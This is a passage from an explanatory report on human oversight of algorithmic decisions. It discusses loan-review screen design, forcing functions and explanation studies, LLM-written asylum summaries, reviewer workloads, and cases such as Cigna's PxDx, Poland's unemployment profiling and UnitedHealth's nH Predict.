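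Some of these facts are available only from the applicant or another company, so the officer also needs a way to pause the case and ask for them. The screen should make that option as easy to choose as approval or refusal. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice were less willing to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

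Reviewers also need to know the system's weaknesses, for instance that it cannot distinguish a disputed debt from a real one or that it predicts poorly for people with short credit histories. The ICO's post suggested telling reviewers roughly how often the system is wrong and giving them a confidence score for each output.

Confidence scores also carry a risk. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people decide on eight loan applications each. When the AI's stated confidence was high, participants followed it more and made less mental effort. Relying on the score in this way is useful only if predictions given 90% confidence are right nine times out of ten. Even then, the score can mislead if the data are wrong, since a default recorded by mistake could raise the model's confidence in a refusal.

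*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends showing a range instead of a single number. If the officer had seen a score of "540 to 610" against a threshold of 600, they would at least have known that the case was close.

### Whether to show the recommendation first

Most screens show reviewers the AI's recommendation immediately. A deployer can instead hide it until reviewers have recorded their own judgement or asked to see it. Researchers call such designs *cognitive forcing functions* because the designs interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes how checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose in those fields.

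In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but it misidentified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they decided first and could then revise, clicked to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it. The analysis covered 199 people.

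| Identifying the key ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs found the right ingredient more than three times as often as those who saw the suggestion at once. This was a medium to large effect (Cohen's *d* = 0.66, which can be read like the Hedges' *g* used earlier). They also followed wrong advice less often, but this effect was smaller (*d* = 0.36). On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, the forcing designs raised correct answers from 3% to 9% when the AI was wrong, but did not significantly reduce reliance on the AI. People with no AI still did best on the meals the AI got wrong.

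The forcing designs did not improve overall accuracy across the meals, which suggests that people using them also rejected some good advice. They therefore make most sense where errors are common, such as in the middle band of scores.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A bank that asks its officers which screen they prefer may therefore choose the one with which they catch the fewest AI errors. The forcing designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. These people also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the simple ones.

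Later results are mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimates from tissue samples before seeing an AI's. On average they then moved about halfway towards the AI's figure, whether that made their estimate better or worse, and they moved further under time pressure. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, a review of language models' roles in decisions, cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

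Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between their three forcing designs, so a lender can choose on practical grounds. Asking the officer for her judgement first leaves a record of what she thought before she saw the score, which would help the lender rebut Colorado's presumption that the score influenced her. The record also shows how often the score changes her mind. Hiding the recommendation until she asks for it is cheaper, but a busy officer will probably just click to see it.

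### Why explanations often fail

The screen should also show the reasons for a score, but they help less than one might expect. Most explanations are *feature-based*: they list the factors that raised or lowered the score. In the loan case, one might read "recent default: minus 70 points". That would accurately describe how the system reached 570, and it would make the refusal look better founded even though the default was false.

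*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, tested explanations on 8,860 UK adults. Each participant imagined being the applicant and chose whether to accept or challenge each of five credit decisions, two correct and three wrong. In one wrong refusal, the algorithm had recorded a debt-collection account that did not exist. In another, it relied on a single factor and ignored an income of £180,000. In the third, it left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

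One group of participants saw all the data available to the algorithm, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants. A second group saw only the factors the algorithm had used, with the source, average, importance and direction of each. A third group saw the same information as the second, plus the exact decision rule. The table gives the share of correct judgements in these three groups.

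| Decision | All available data | Factors used and their importance | The same, plus the decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 82% | 78% | 75% |
| Wrong: false debt record | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Wrong: relied on one factor | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Wrong: ignored relevant facts | 51% | 36% | 31% |

A fourth version, which gave the factors and their importance but no sources or averages, scored 79% overall. Participants who learned more about the algorithm's reasoning felt more confident about challenging a wrong decision (76–78% against 72%) but were worse at it. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule is sensible.

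Nearly everyone spotted the false debt, because the applicant's true history was on the same page and the researchers had told them to treat it as correct. The officer in the loan case faced the same kind of error without the true history. The participants were consumers, not lending staff, and the algorithm was simplified, so the percentages would not apply to a bank. Still, the list of all the data helped people most with the two errors of reasoning, probably because it showed them what the algorithm had left out.

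More elaborate explanations can do more harm. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to decide on ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The groups differed in how they could explore the reasons for the advice. The researchers measured how often participants who had first been right kept their answer when the AI was wrong.

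Participants given no explanation kept the right answer 57% of the time. That fell to 29% with a dashboard offering five kinds of explanation, and to 23% and 26% with two scripted chatbots. Participants who could question a chatbot powered by GPT-4 kept the right answer only 11% of the time. The GPT-4 group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes for people without explanations, and understood the least about which factors influenced the AI.

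Explanations also moved people towards good advice. Participants who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one 35% of the time without an explanation and 60% with one of the scripted chatbots. These gains roughly cancelled out the losses, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The explanations made people more likely to follow the AI without helping them tell good advice from bad. He and colleagues attribute this to an *illusion of explanatory depth*, the feeling of understanding something better than one does. Each person saw only about three wrong recommendations, so the percentages are rough. Everyone in this experiment had made their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice, and a persuasive explanation still undid much of the benefit of doing so.

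Explanations seem to help when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem unaided. That fits the Los Angeles experiment, where the explanation was a quotation that students could look up. The officer can check a list of factors this way only if each factor links to the record behind it.

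*Counterfactual* explanations, which give the smallest change that would reverse the recommendation, may also help. In Cau and Spano's experiment they improved accuracy, even though participants found them harder to understand, while feature-based explanations did no better than the alternatives. For the loan, a counterfactual could read "without the recorded default, the system would recommend approval", which directs the officer to the one fact worth checking by phone. However, counterfactuals were among the explanations on the dashboard that misled He and colleagues' participants.

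Other explanations are about discrimination. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions about invented candidates without AI, with an AI's recommendation, and with a fairness explanation added to the recommendation. The paper reports that the explanations made decisions fairer. For hiring, Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes re-scoring each applicant as if she belonged to the advantaged group and naming the factors behind any change in score. This would give a recruiter information she could not get from reading one CV. But Barach evaluated the method on public datasets rather than with recruiters.

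### Summaries written by language models

A score is clearly a judgement, but a reviewer can treat a summary as if it were the file itself. If the summary leaves out a fact, a reviewer who relies on it has no sign that anything is missing. The summary the officer read mentioned the default, so she could at least have asked about it. If the applicant had attached the phone company's letter and the summary had omitted it, she would have had no reason to look for it.

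The UK Home Office has tested such summaries on asylum claims, where an interview transcript can exceed 50 pages. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that staff with a summary spent 23 minutes (32%) less on average reviewing transcripts. Checks on a sample found similar decision quality with and without the tool, and none of the staff interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions.

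This offers only limited reassurance, because specialists read every summary before the pilot used it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore hardly tested what happens when staff receive a bad summary. Staff also can't report being misled by an omission they never learn about. The designers left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot simple, and some staff saved little time as a result.

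The tool went into operation in April 2026. In *Asylum*, Norris (2026), the responsible minister, told Parliament that officials must still read all the evidence before they decide a claim. If they do, an omission in the summary should not matter much. But the tool's main measured benefit is that staff spend less time on the transcript, and managers who come to count on the 23 minutes saved will make the rule harder to keep.

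The campaign organisation Open Rights Group objects that any summary requires choosing what to include, and that the Home Office has refused to disclose the instructions it gives the model. Applicants are the people most likely to notice that something important is missing, but they do not see the summaries, according to a legal opinion reported by the immigration information service EIN.

A summary's wording matters, as well as what it omits. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), recruitment experts compared pairs of AI summaries of the same candidate without seeing the CV. The summaries differed in small ways, such as whether they included figures, yet the experts generally had a clear preference for one summary. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) links the evaluative language in AI summaries of CVs to the candidate's name. If both effects occur in practice, a candidate's name could affect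 her chances before a recruiter opens her CV.

A model's written reasons for its recommendation need similar caution. Worledge and colleagues cite research showing that such reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Who Does What?* cites a study in which explanations led people to overestimate a language model's accuracy. The loan experiment with the GPT-4 chatbot comes closest to showing directly that fluent explanations persuade people to give up a right answer. The evidence on omissions is thinner, because none of these studies measured how many reviewers noticed when a summary left out a decisive fact.

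Highlighting may be a safer way to save time than summarizing. Worledge and colleagues describe an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither time nor quality. A highlighter, like a summary, can miss an important sentence, but it leaves that sentence on the page for the reviewer to find. A lender that still wants summaries can link each statement to its source and list any documents the summary doesn't cover.

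### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Explanations have failings, but these don't justify giving reviewers no reasons at all. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications its officials should check by hand. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

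An official in that position knows only that something may be wrong in the file. She can't check the specific suspicion, so she has to look for any irregularity, and if she looks long enough she will often find one, such as a missing signature. She also can't tell whether the file was flagged for a bad reason. The model counted not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, which the Dutch data protection authority later found discriminatory. If the screen had listed nationality among the reasons, some officials might have objected, and the others would at least have known that nationality was being used.

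Tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused of fraud or had to repay large sums, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Better information for officials would not have prevented all of this, because the authority also investigated whole groups of parents for fraud independently of the model, and it applied the law so strictly that a small error could cost a family its entire benefit for the year.

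### Two screens for the same loan

The table compares the bank's original screen with a redesigned one, which opens with the file and shows the recommendation only after the officer has recorded a provisional view.

| Original screen | Redesigned screen | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| The score and "decline" appear at once | The officer first chooses "approve", "refuse" or "need more information" | People catch more errors if they think before they see advice, and the bank can see when the score changes her mind |
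| A summary replaces the file | The payslips, bank statements and credit entries appear with key passages highlighted | She can check a fact in seconds, and nothing disappears from the file |
| "Recent default" | "Default reported by phone company in March; not confirmed with the company" | She can see where the claim came from and whom to ask |
| Nothing from the applicant | The applicant's answer to "Is anything in your credit record wrong?" | The model did not use this answer, and the applicant is the person most likely to know |
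| 570, in red | "540 to 610; threshold 600", in plain type | A range shows that the case is close, and red suggests an answer |
| No reasons | "Without the recorded default, the system would recommend approval" | This identifies the fact that decides the case |
| No warnings | "The system cannot detect disputed debts", with the error rate from recent sample checks | She knows which kind of error to look for and how common errors are |
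| One click to confirm, a form to override | A short written reason for any decision | Agreement no longer takes less work than disagreement |
| Only "confirm" and "override" | A button that sends a question to the applicant or the phone company and pauses the case | She can resolve a doubt without having to guess |

On the redesigned screen, the applicant can write that the phone company cancelled the bill, and the officer can ask the company to confirm it before she decides. Support for the individual changes comes from separate experiments, many with members of the public, and from reasoning about cases like this one. A bank would still need to test the whole screen with its own officers, and it would have to give them more than three minutes per file.

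## Setting caseloads that leave time to review

An investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, published in March 2023, found that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. They spent about 100 hours on these refusals, an average of 1.2 seconds each, which is too little time for any screen design to help a reviewer.

The doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the code for a test or treatment with the diagnosis code on the claim. Cigna pays if the combination is on its list of accepted ones, and otherwise sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor it employs to review claims. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that directors signed refusals of these claims in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that it "takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

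One refusal went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor had ordered a $350 vitamin D test. The test confirmed a deficiency, but Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. The director who signed the refusal had turned down about 60,000 claims in a month. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

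Cigna had been paying many small claims without question because refusing one the ordinary way, with a nurse and then a doctor reviewing it, could cost a few hundred dollars. PxDx made it cheap to refuse them. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, said that reviewing every refusal manually would mean hiring many more medical directors.

Cigna rejects this account. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple matching software that covers about 50 low-cost procedures and affects payment only after treatment. On its "key facts" page, Cigna adds that the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that doctors can resubmit a refused claim with an updated code. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, Cigna said that each refused claim gets individual review and that no more than 50 go to a doctor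 at a time. That limit is consistent with the former doctor's description of batches.

Cigna has a point that a doctor has little to examine when two codes don't match, but a doctor's signature adds nothing if there is nothing to examine. The evidence that might have changed the result for van Terheyden was in a file that the process did not require anyone to open.

### What the Cigna litigation has established

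Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that their insurance plans promised a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that Cigna could not read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also accepted that, on the patients' account, a doctor with 1.2 seconds per request could not even oversee the algorithm.

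At that stage, a judge must assume the alleged facts are true, so the ruling does not establish how long the doctors took. Drozd also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that covered their treatments. Three of the six patients lost their remaining claims too, after Cigna produced evidence that it had not used PxDx on them.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to determine medical necessity but denies that it is an "algorithm". By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend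 Deadlines* (2026), and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

Caseload figures allow a rough check that doesn't depend on the disputed average. ProPublica saw a spreadsheet in which one director had 121,000 refusals in January and February 2022. Even if that director did nothing else for 40 working days, at six productive hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds per claim. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the spreadsheet.

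### How many reviewers a caseload needs

The same arithmetic works in advance:

**Reviewers needed = cases per day × minutes per case ÷ productive minutes per reviewer per day**

Suppose that at the lender with 2,000 applications a day, a proper review takes six minutes and each reviewer has six productive hours (360 minutes) a day. The last column uses the earlier assumptions about where the system's 100 daily errors fall.

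| What people review | Cases per day | Reviewers needed | Reviewing time per error within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every application | 2,000 | 34 | 2 hours |
| Refusals only | 600 | 10 | 65 minutes |
| Middle band of scores | 300 | 5 | 30 minutes |

If the lender employs only ten reviewers for all 2,000 applications, each application gets 1.8 minutes. That is too little time to read three months of bank statements, let alone phone a creditor.

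The result is only as accurate as the estimate of minutes per case, which the lender should measure by having experienced officers review a sample of files without a target. It should use the mean rather than the time a typical file takes. If four files in five take four minutes and the fifth takes 14, the mean is six. A manager who plans for the typical four minutes will hire 23 people instead of 34, and the officers will have to make up the difference by spending less time on the difficult files.

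The formula also gives the number of people needed at work each day, not the number the lender must employ. If 15% are on leave or ill on an average day, the lender needs to employ 40 people to have 34 working. If officers also pause one application in 20 to ask the applicant a question, and each pause adds ten minutes, reviewing every application takes nearly three more people.

Some days will bring 2,600 applications. The lender should decide beforehand whether the extra 600 wait until the next day or reviewers speed up, because without a rule the reviewers will almost certainly speed up.

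An outsider can rearrange the formula to calculate the maximum average review time per case from the number of cases, reviewers and productive hours. A deployer trying to rebut Colorado's presumption would find 1.8 minutes per application hard to defend.

### Why more minutes are not enough

A lender that hires all 34 people still has to allow for their limited attention. People who watch for rare events get worse at it over time, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed roughly 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that.

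The double jumps in Mackworth's experiment lasted only a moment, but a loan file stays on the screen until the officer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between the older vigilance experiments and medical screening. An officer's performance may therefore decline less over a long shift than that of Mackworth's volunteers did.

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when the image stays in view. This is called the *low-prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a mock baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only how often targets appear has raised misses from 10% to 30–40% or more. Training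 offers little protection, since radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes.

The usual explanation is that when people expect nearly every bag to be safe, they want more evidence before they report a target and give up looking sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. Each of the 60 participants looked for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays, and after a quarter of the displays they said whether they had been thinking about the task. Those who had a target in 10% of displays missed a larger share of targets than those who had one in half, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference.

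If boredom or low expectations cause the misses, giving people more time will not help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the effect, including making people answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also produced more false alarms. Rewards can reduce the effect, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rarity influenced people more strongly than reward did. Spending more time also did not protect users of the GPT-4 chatbot in the loan experiment.

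Finding a T is very different from judging whether a default is real, so a lender can't apply these percentages to loan reviews. The effect could even reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people applied its label more readily. Loan officers seldom learn whether they were right either, so some might respond to rare errors by objecting too often.

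Direct tests with AI recommendations are scarce. The nearest evidence, from Dell'Acqua's recruiters and the pathologists under time pressure, points to too little checking.

### What each way of reducing the load costs

**Narrowing the set** that people review, by the methods compared earlier, eases both problems. Five people can spend six minutes on each file in the middle band, where one recommendation in five is wrong, compared with one in 20 across all applications. Errors in the band are still rare by the standards of this research, since Caruso and colleagues count anything from 1% to 30% as low prevalence. However, nobody catches the errors outside the set.

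**A daily cap** on files per officer protects the time for each case when volume rises. At six minutes per file, the cap would be 60, and applicants would wait longer on busy days. An officer could still rush through all 60 files in a morning. A minimum time per file would not necessarily prevent this, because forcing people to slow down did not help in the search experiments, and an officer can wait out a timer without reading.

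**Rotating tasks** breaks up the long stretches in which minds wander. An officer might review for 90 minutes, then phone applicants or assess a few loans from scratch with no score, which also keeps her in practice. If rotation leaves four hours a day for reviewing, the middle band needs eight people instead of five. Their other work offsets some of the extra staffing, but the lender also has to train everyone for more than one job. The lender can only guess at the right length for a stint until it tries several.

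**Banning bulk approval** means that an officer has to open each case and record a decision on it separately. This takes much more staff time where most cases have been decided in batches. At one minute per claim, Cigna's 300,000 refusals would have taken 5,000 hours, or about 21 doctors working full-time for the two months. The log then shows when each decision was made, so a manager can see who is clicking through, though the ban can't make anyone read the cases. Duplicate applications can reasonably remain an exception.

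**Varying the depth of review** need not take more time overall. Ten officers can give all 600 refusals six minutes each, or give 480 of them four minutes and the other 120 14 minutes. It is hard to decide whose case should get less time. The size of the loan is a poor guide, because £500 can matter more to someone with no savings than £20,000 does to someone with a good salary. Cigna used PxDx for cheap procedures, but acknowledged in its planning documents that adding a nerve test to the list could increase patients' out-of-pocket costs.

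The lender with ten reviewers could combine several of these. The middle band takes 30 hours of reviewing a day. If another 150 refusals rest on a single adverse record, reviewing them takes 15 hours. A 2% sample of everything else takes about three hours, and 12 contested refusals at 20 minutes each take four. The total is 52 hours a day, which is work for just under nine people and leaves one to cover absences and busy days.

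### Signs of overload in the logs

Most case-management systems record when an officer opens a file and when she decides, which is enough to detect many overloaded teams. Cigna had such data, and ProPublica reports that the company's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Scoring reviewers on speed pushes them to go faster and can also discourage overrides.

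| Sign | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in less time than the file takes to read | The officer relied on the score or summary | One fact settled the case, such as an applicant under 18 |
| Many approvals within a minute or two | She is confirming in bulk, one click at a time | She read several files first and then recorded the decisions |
| Fewer overrides late in the shift | Her attention is fading | Easier files arrive in the afternoon |
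| Long and short files take equally long | She is working to a quota | The extra pages are standard terms |
| Fewer questions to applicants when the queue is long | She has no time to resolve doubts | The application form has improved |

Adults read about 240 words a minute, so a file with 1,500 words of relevant text takes around six minutes to read, and an officer who decides after 40 seconds can have read only about 160 words. The lender should look at the distribution of review times as well as the average, because one file left open over lunch can raise the average enough to hide a dozen that were decided in ten seconds each.

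Detecting a drop in overrides takes more data. An officer who reviews 60 files a day and overrides 5% of them makes three overrides a day, so a single afternoon with few or none is not evidence of a problem. Over 20 working days, ten such officers would make about 300 overrides in the first halves of their shifts. If they made 240 in the second halves, chance would be an unlikely explanation, provided that the system assigns files at random through the day. The same proportional drop for one officer, from 30 to 24, could easily be chance.

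When the signs appear across a team, the lender should assign fewer files before it questions anyone's diligence. Officers who expect a reprimand for fast decisions can leave files open longer, so the lender should also check which documents they opened.

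## Giving reviewers the authority, skill and incentive to disagree

Even with six minutes for the file and the phone company's letter on her screen, the lending officer might still confirm the refusal because she expects trouble from her manager if she overrides it, or because she no longer trusts her own reading of a credit file. A sentence in a manual can give her formal authority to disagree, but her practical freedom to do so depends on her targets, paperwork, manager and skill, so an assessor has to check it separately.

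Some overseers lack even formal authority. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU institutions' data protection regulator, gives the example of school exam grades in 2020. The exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust grades to each school's past results, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. A lack of formal authority is easy to spot in written rules, but overseers who have authority may still not use it, as staff in Poland's job centres hardly ever did.

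### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted every unemployed person into one of three groups, or "profiles". A counsellor interviewed the person, and software added up points for the answers to 24 questions. A higher score supposedly meant the person was less employable. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, anyone with more than 22 points went into the second group, or into the third if they had more than 59.

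A person's group determined what help they could get. People in the first group mainly got help finding vacancies, while those in the second could also apply for training, subsidised jobs and other programmes. The third group, around 30% of the total, had no access to the regular programmes, and job centres rarely ran the optional ones meant for them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that this may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

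Some of the scoring had little to do with a person's chances of finding work. Someone who had registered mainly to get health insurance received four points, and someone who thought the job centre should find them a job received seven. Every woman received one extra point, so a man with 59 points stayed in the second group while a woman who gave the same answers went into the third.

Counsellors could change the group the software assigned. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that about half of counsellors had done so at least once, but that they changed only 0.58% of all cases. In later work, they put the share below 4%. Counsellors are unlikely to have agreed with the software in nearly every other case. In an official evaluation cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their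 daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

The software made it harder to disagree than to agree. A counsellor who changed a group had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and a highlighted message warned her that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". Accepting the result required no explanation. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, so even a short justification would have added much to the work. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

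In many offices counsellors effectively let the computer decide, while in others they treated its result as one part of a wider assessment. Every office had the same software, so local management and habits probably explain much of the difference. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research on oversight has focused on the limits of people's thinking and neglected such conditions. She groups the influences on Polish caseworkers under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

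Counsellors also influenced results in a way the override rate did not capture. They chose the standard answer that best matched what a person had said. The 22 listed obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so for a homeless person one counsellor would tick "too much competition" or "lack of job-seeking skills", depending on what she thought the real problem was. Some staff made sure homeless people ended up in the third group whatever their score.

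Pressure from outside the job centres ended the system. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court to get the scoring rules published. The national audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the constitutional court ruled on a formal point, that parliament should have specified in law which data the system could use, and the government abolished profiling in 2019. The counsellors were best placed to see individual mistakes, but they changed only about one case in 170.

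### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Polish counsellors worried about having to defend an override. Staff at a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer, allegedly had a numerical target for staying close to an algorithm's forecast.

The subsidiary, naviHealth, built a tool called nH Predict. It compares a patient with about six million others and forecasts how many days of care the patient will need, for instance in a nursing home after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth used it for members of Medicare Advantage, the private version of America's public health insurance for older people. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit that accuses UnitedHealth of using the tool to deny care.

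Staff at naviHealth risked discipline if they missed a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast days, according to reporting by the health news site STAT on the company's internal documents. Potter (2026), a former insurance executive and critic of the industry, relays this reporting in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

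For a single 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to the average stay, a coordinator with 50 such patients could allow ten extra days in total. Patients with the same fracture recover at different speeds, so a coordinator who gave one patient two extra weeks would have to shorten other patients' stays to meet the target. She would formally be free to disagree with any forecast, but could seldom do so and still meet the target.

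UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) records the company's argument that the plaintiffs start from a "faulty premise", and leaves that dispute for later. Even if doctors made every final decision, a target for the coordinators could still have affected their recommendations to those doctors.

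The plaintiffs also allege that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed. People often quote this as the tool's error rate, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and they may have had unusually strong cases.

No court has decided whether the allegations are true. The judge dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, under which clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care. Those records should show whether the target existed and, if so, how managers enforced it. In August the plaintiffs opposed UnitedHealth's late request to add a defence, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).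 They have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

### Who takes the blame

A reviewer can have good reason to fear overriding the system even without a target. The EDPS notes that people may hold back because of what could happen to them if the system turns out to have been right. In lending, the risk to the reviewer depends on whether the system recommends approving or refusing the loan.

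| The system recommends | The officer | What happens if she is wrong | Who notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Confirms | The bank turns away a reliable borrower | Usually nobody |
| Refusal | Overrides | The borrower defaults | The bank, which finds her name on the override |
| Approval | Confirms | The borrower defaults | The bank, but the system had recommended the loan |
| Approval | Overrides | The bank turns away a reliable borrower | Usually nobody |

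The officer takes a clear personal risk only when she approves someone the system recommended refusing, which is what the woman with the cancelled phone bill needed her to do. If wrongly confirming and wrongly overriding do equal harm, the officer should override whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely to be wrong than right. But if a wrong override would harm her personally nine times as much as a wrong confirmation, she protects herself best by overriding only when she is more than 90% sure the recommendation is wrong.

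However, agreeing with the system does not always protect a reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that operators often take the blame for failures of systems they barely control. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, operators bear the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

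One of her cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Many people nonetheless attributed the accident to operator error. The lending officer was in a similar position when she saw "recent default" on her screen. If a newspaper reported the story, the bank could truthfully reply that an employee had reviewed the application and confirmed the refusal.

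Elish studied a few well-known accidents, so she shows how this kind of blame arises but not how common it is in banks or personnel departments. Such blame also does little to encourage reviewers to override the system, because a refusal they confirm very rarely becomes a scandal, whereas the bank sees every default on a loan that an officer approved against the system's advice.

### Making disagreement safe

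The bank can start by asking for a reason in every case. If a reason takes 20 seconds to write, an officer with 60 files a day spends 20 minutes on them. But she may soon start pasting "agree with score" into each file. It would be better to ask which document she relied on, because the bank can compare her answer with the log of what she opened.

Protecting good-faith overrides means judging them by what the officer knew and checked at the time. If she phoned the creditor, noted the answer and approved the loan, a later default should not count against her. But the protection can't be unconditional, because the studies of hiring managers and bail judges found that many people made results worse by overruling an algorithm. The bank can protect each honest decision and still review an officer's overrides over several months. If the borrowers she approved default much more often than others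 with similar scores, she needs retraining or different work.

The bank should examine wrong confirmations the same way it examines bad overrides. When a complaint reveals that a refusal was wrong, a manager can ask the officer who confirmed it what she checked. Otherwise officers will learn that only disagreement leads to questions.

An officer with a doubt she can't resolve should be able to use **escalation**, passing the file to a senior colleague who has the power to decide it and is not responsible for the team's daily output. The applicant waits longer, and the senior colleague needs time set aside for these files. Escalation can also become a formality, as it may have for the American immigration officers whose supervisors overruled more of their decisions to release people. The bank should record how often escalated cases end with the system's original recommendation, and tell the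 officer why when they do.

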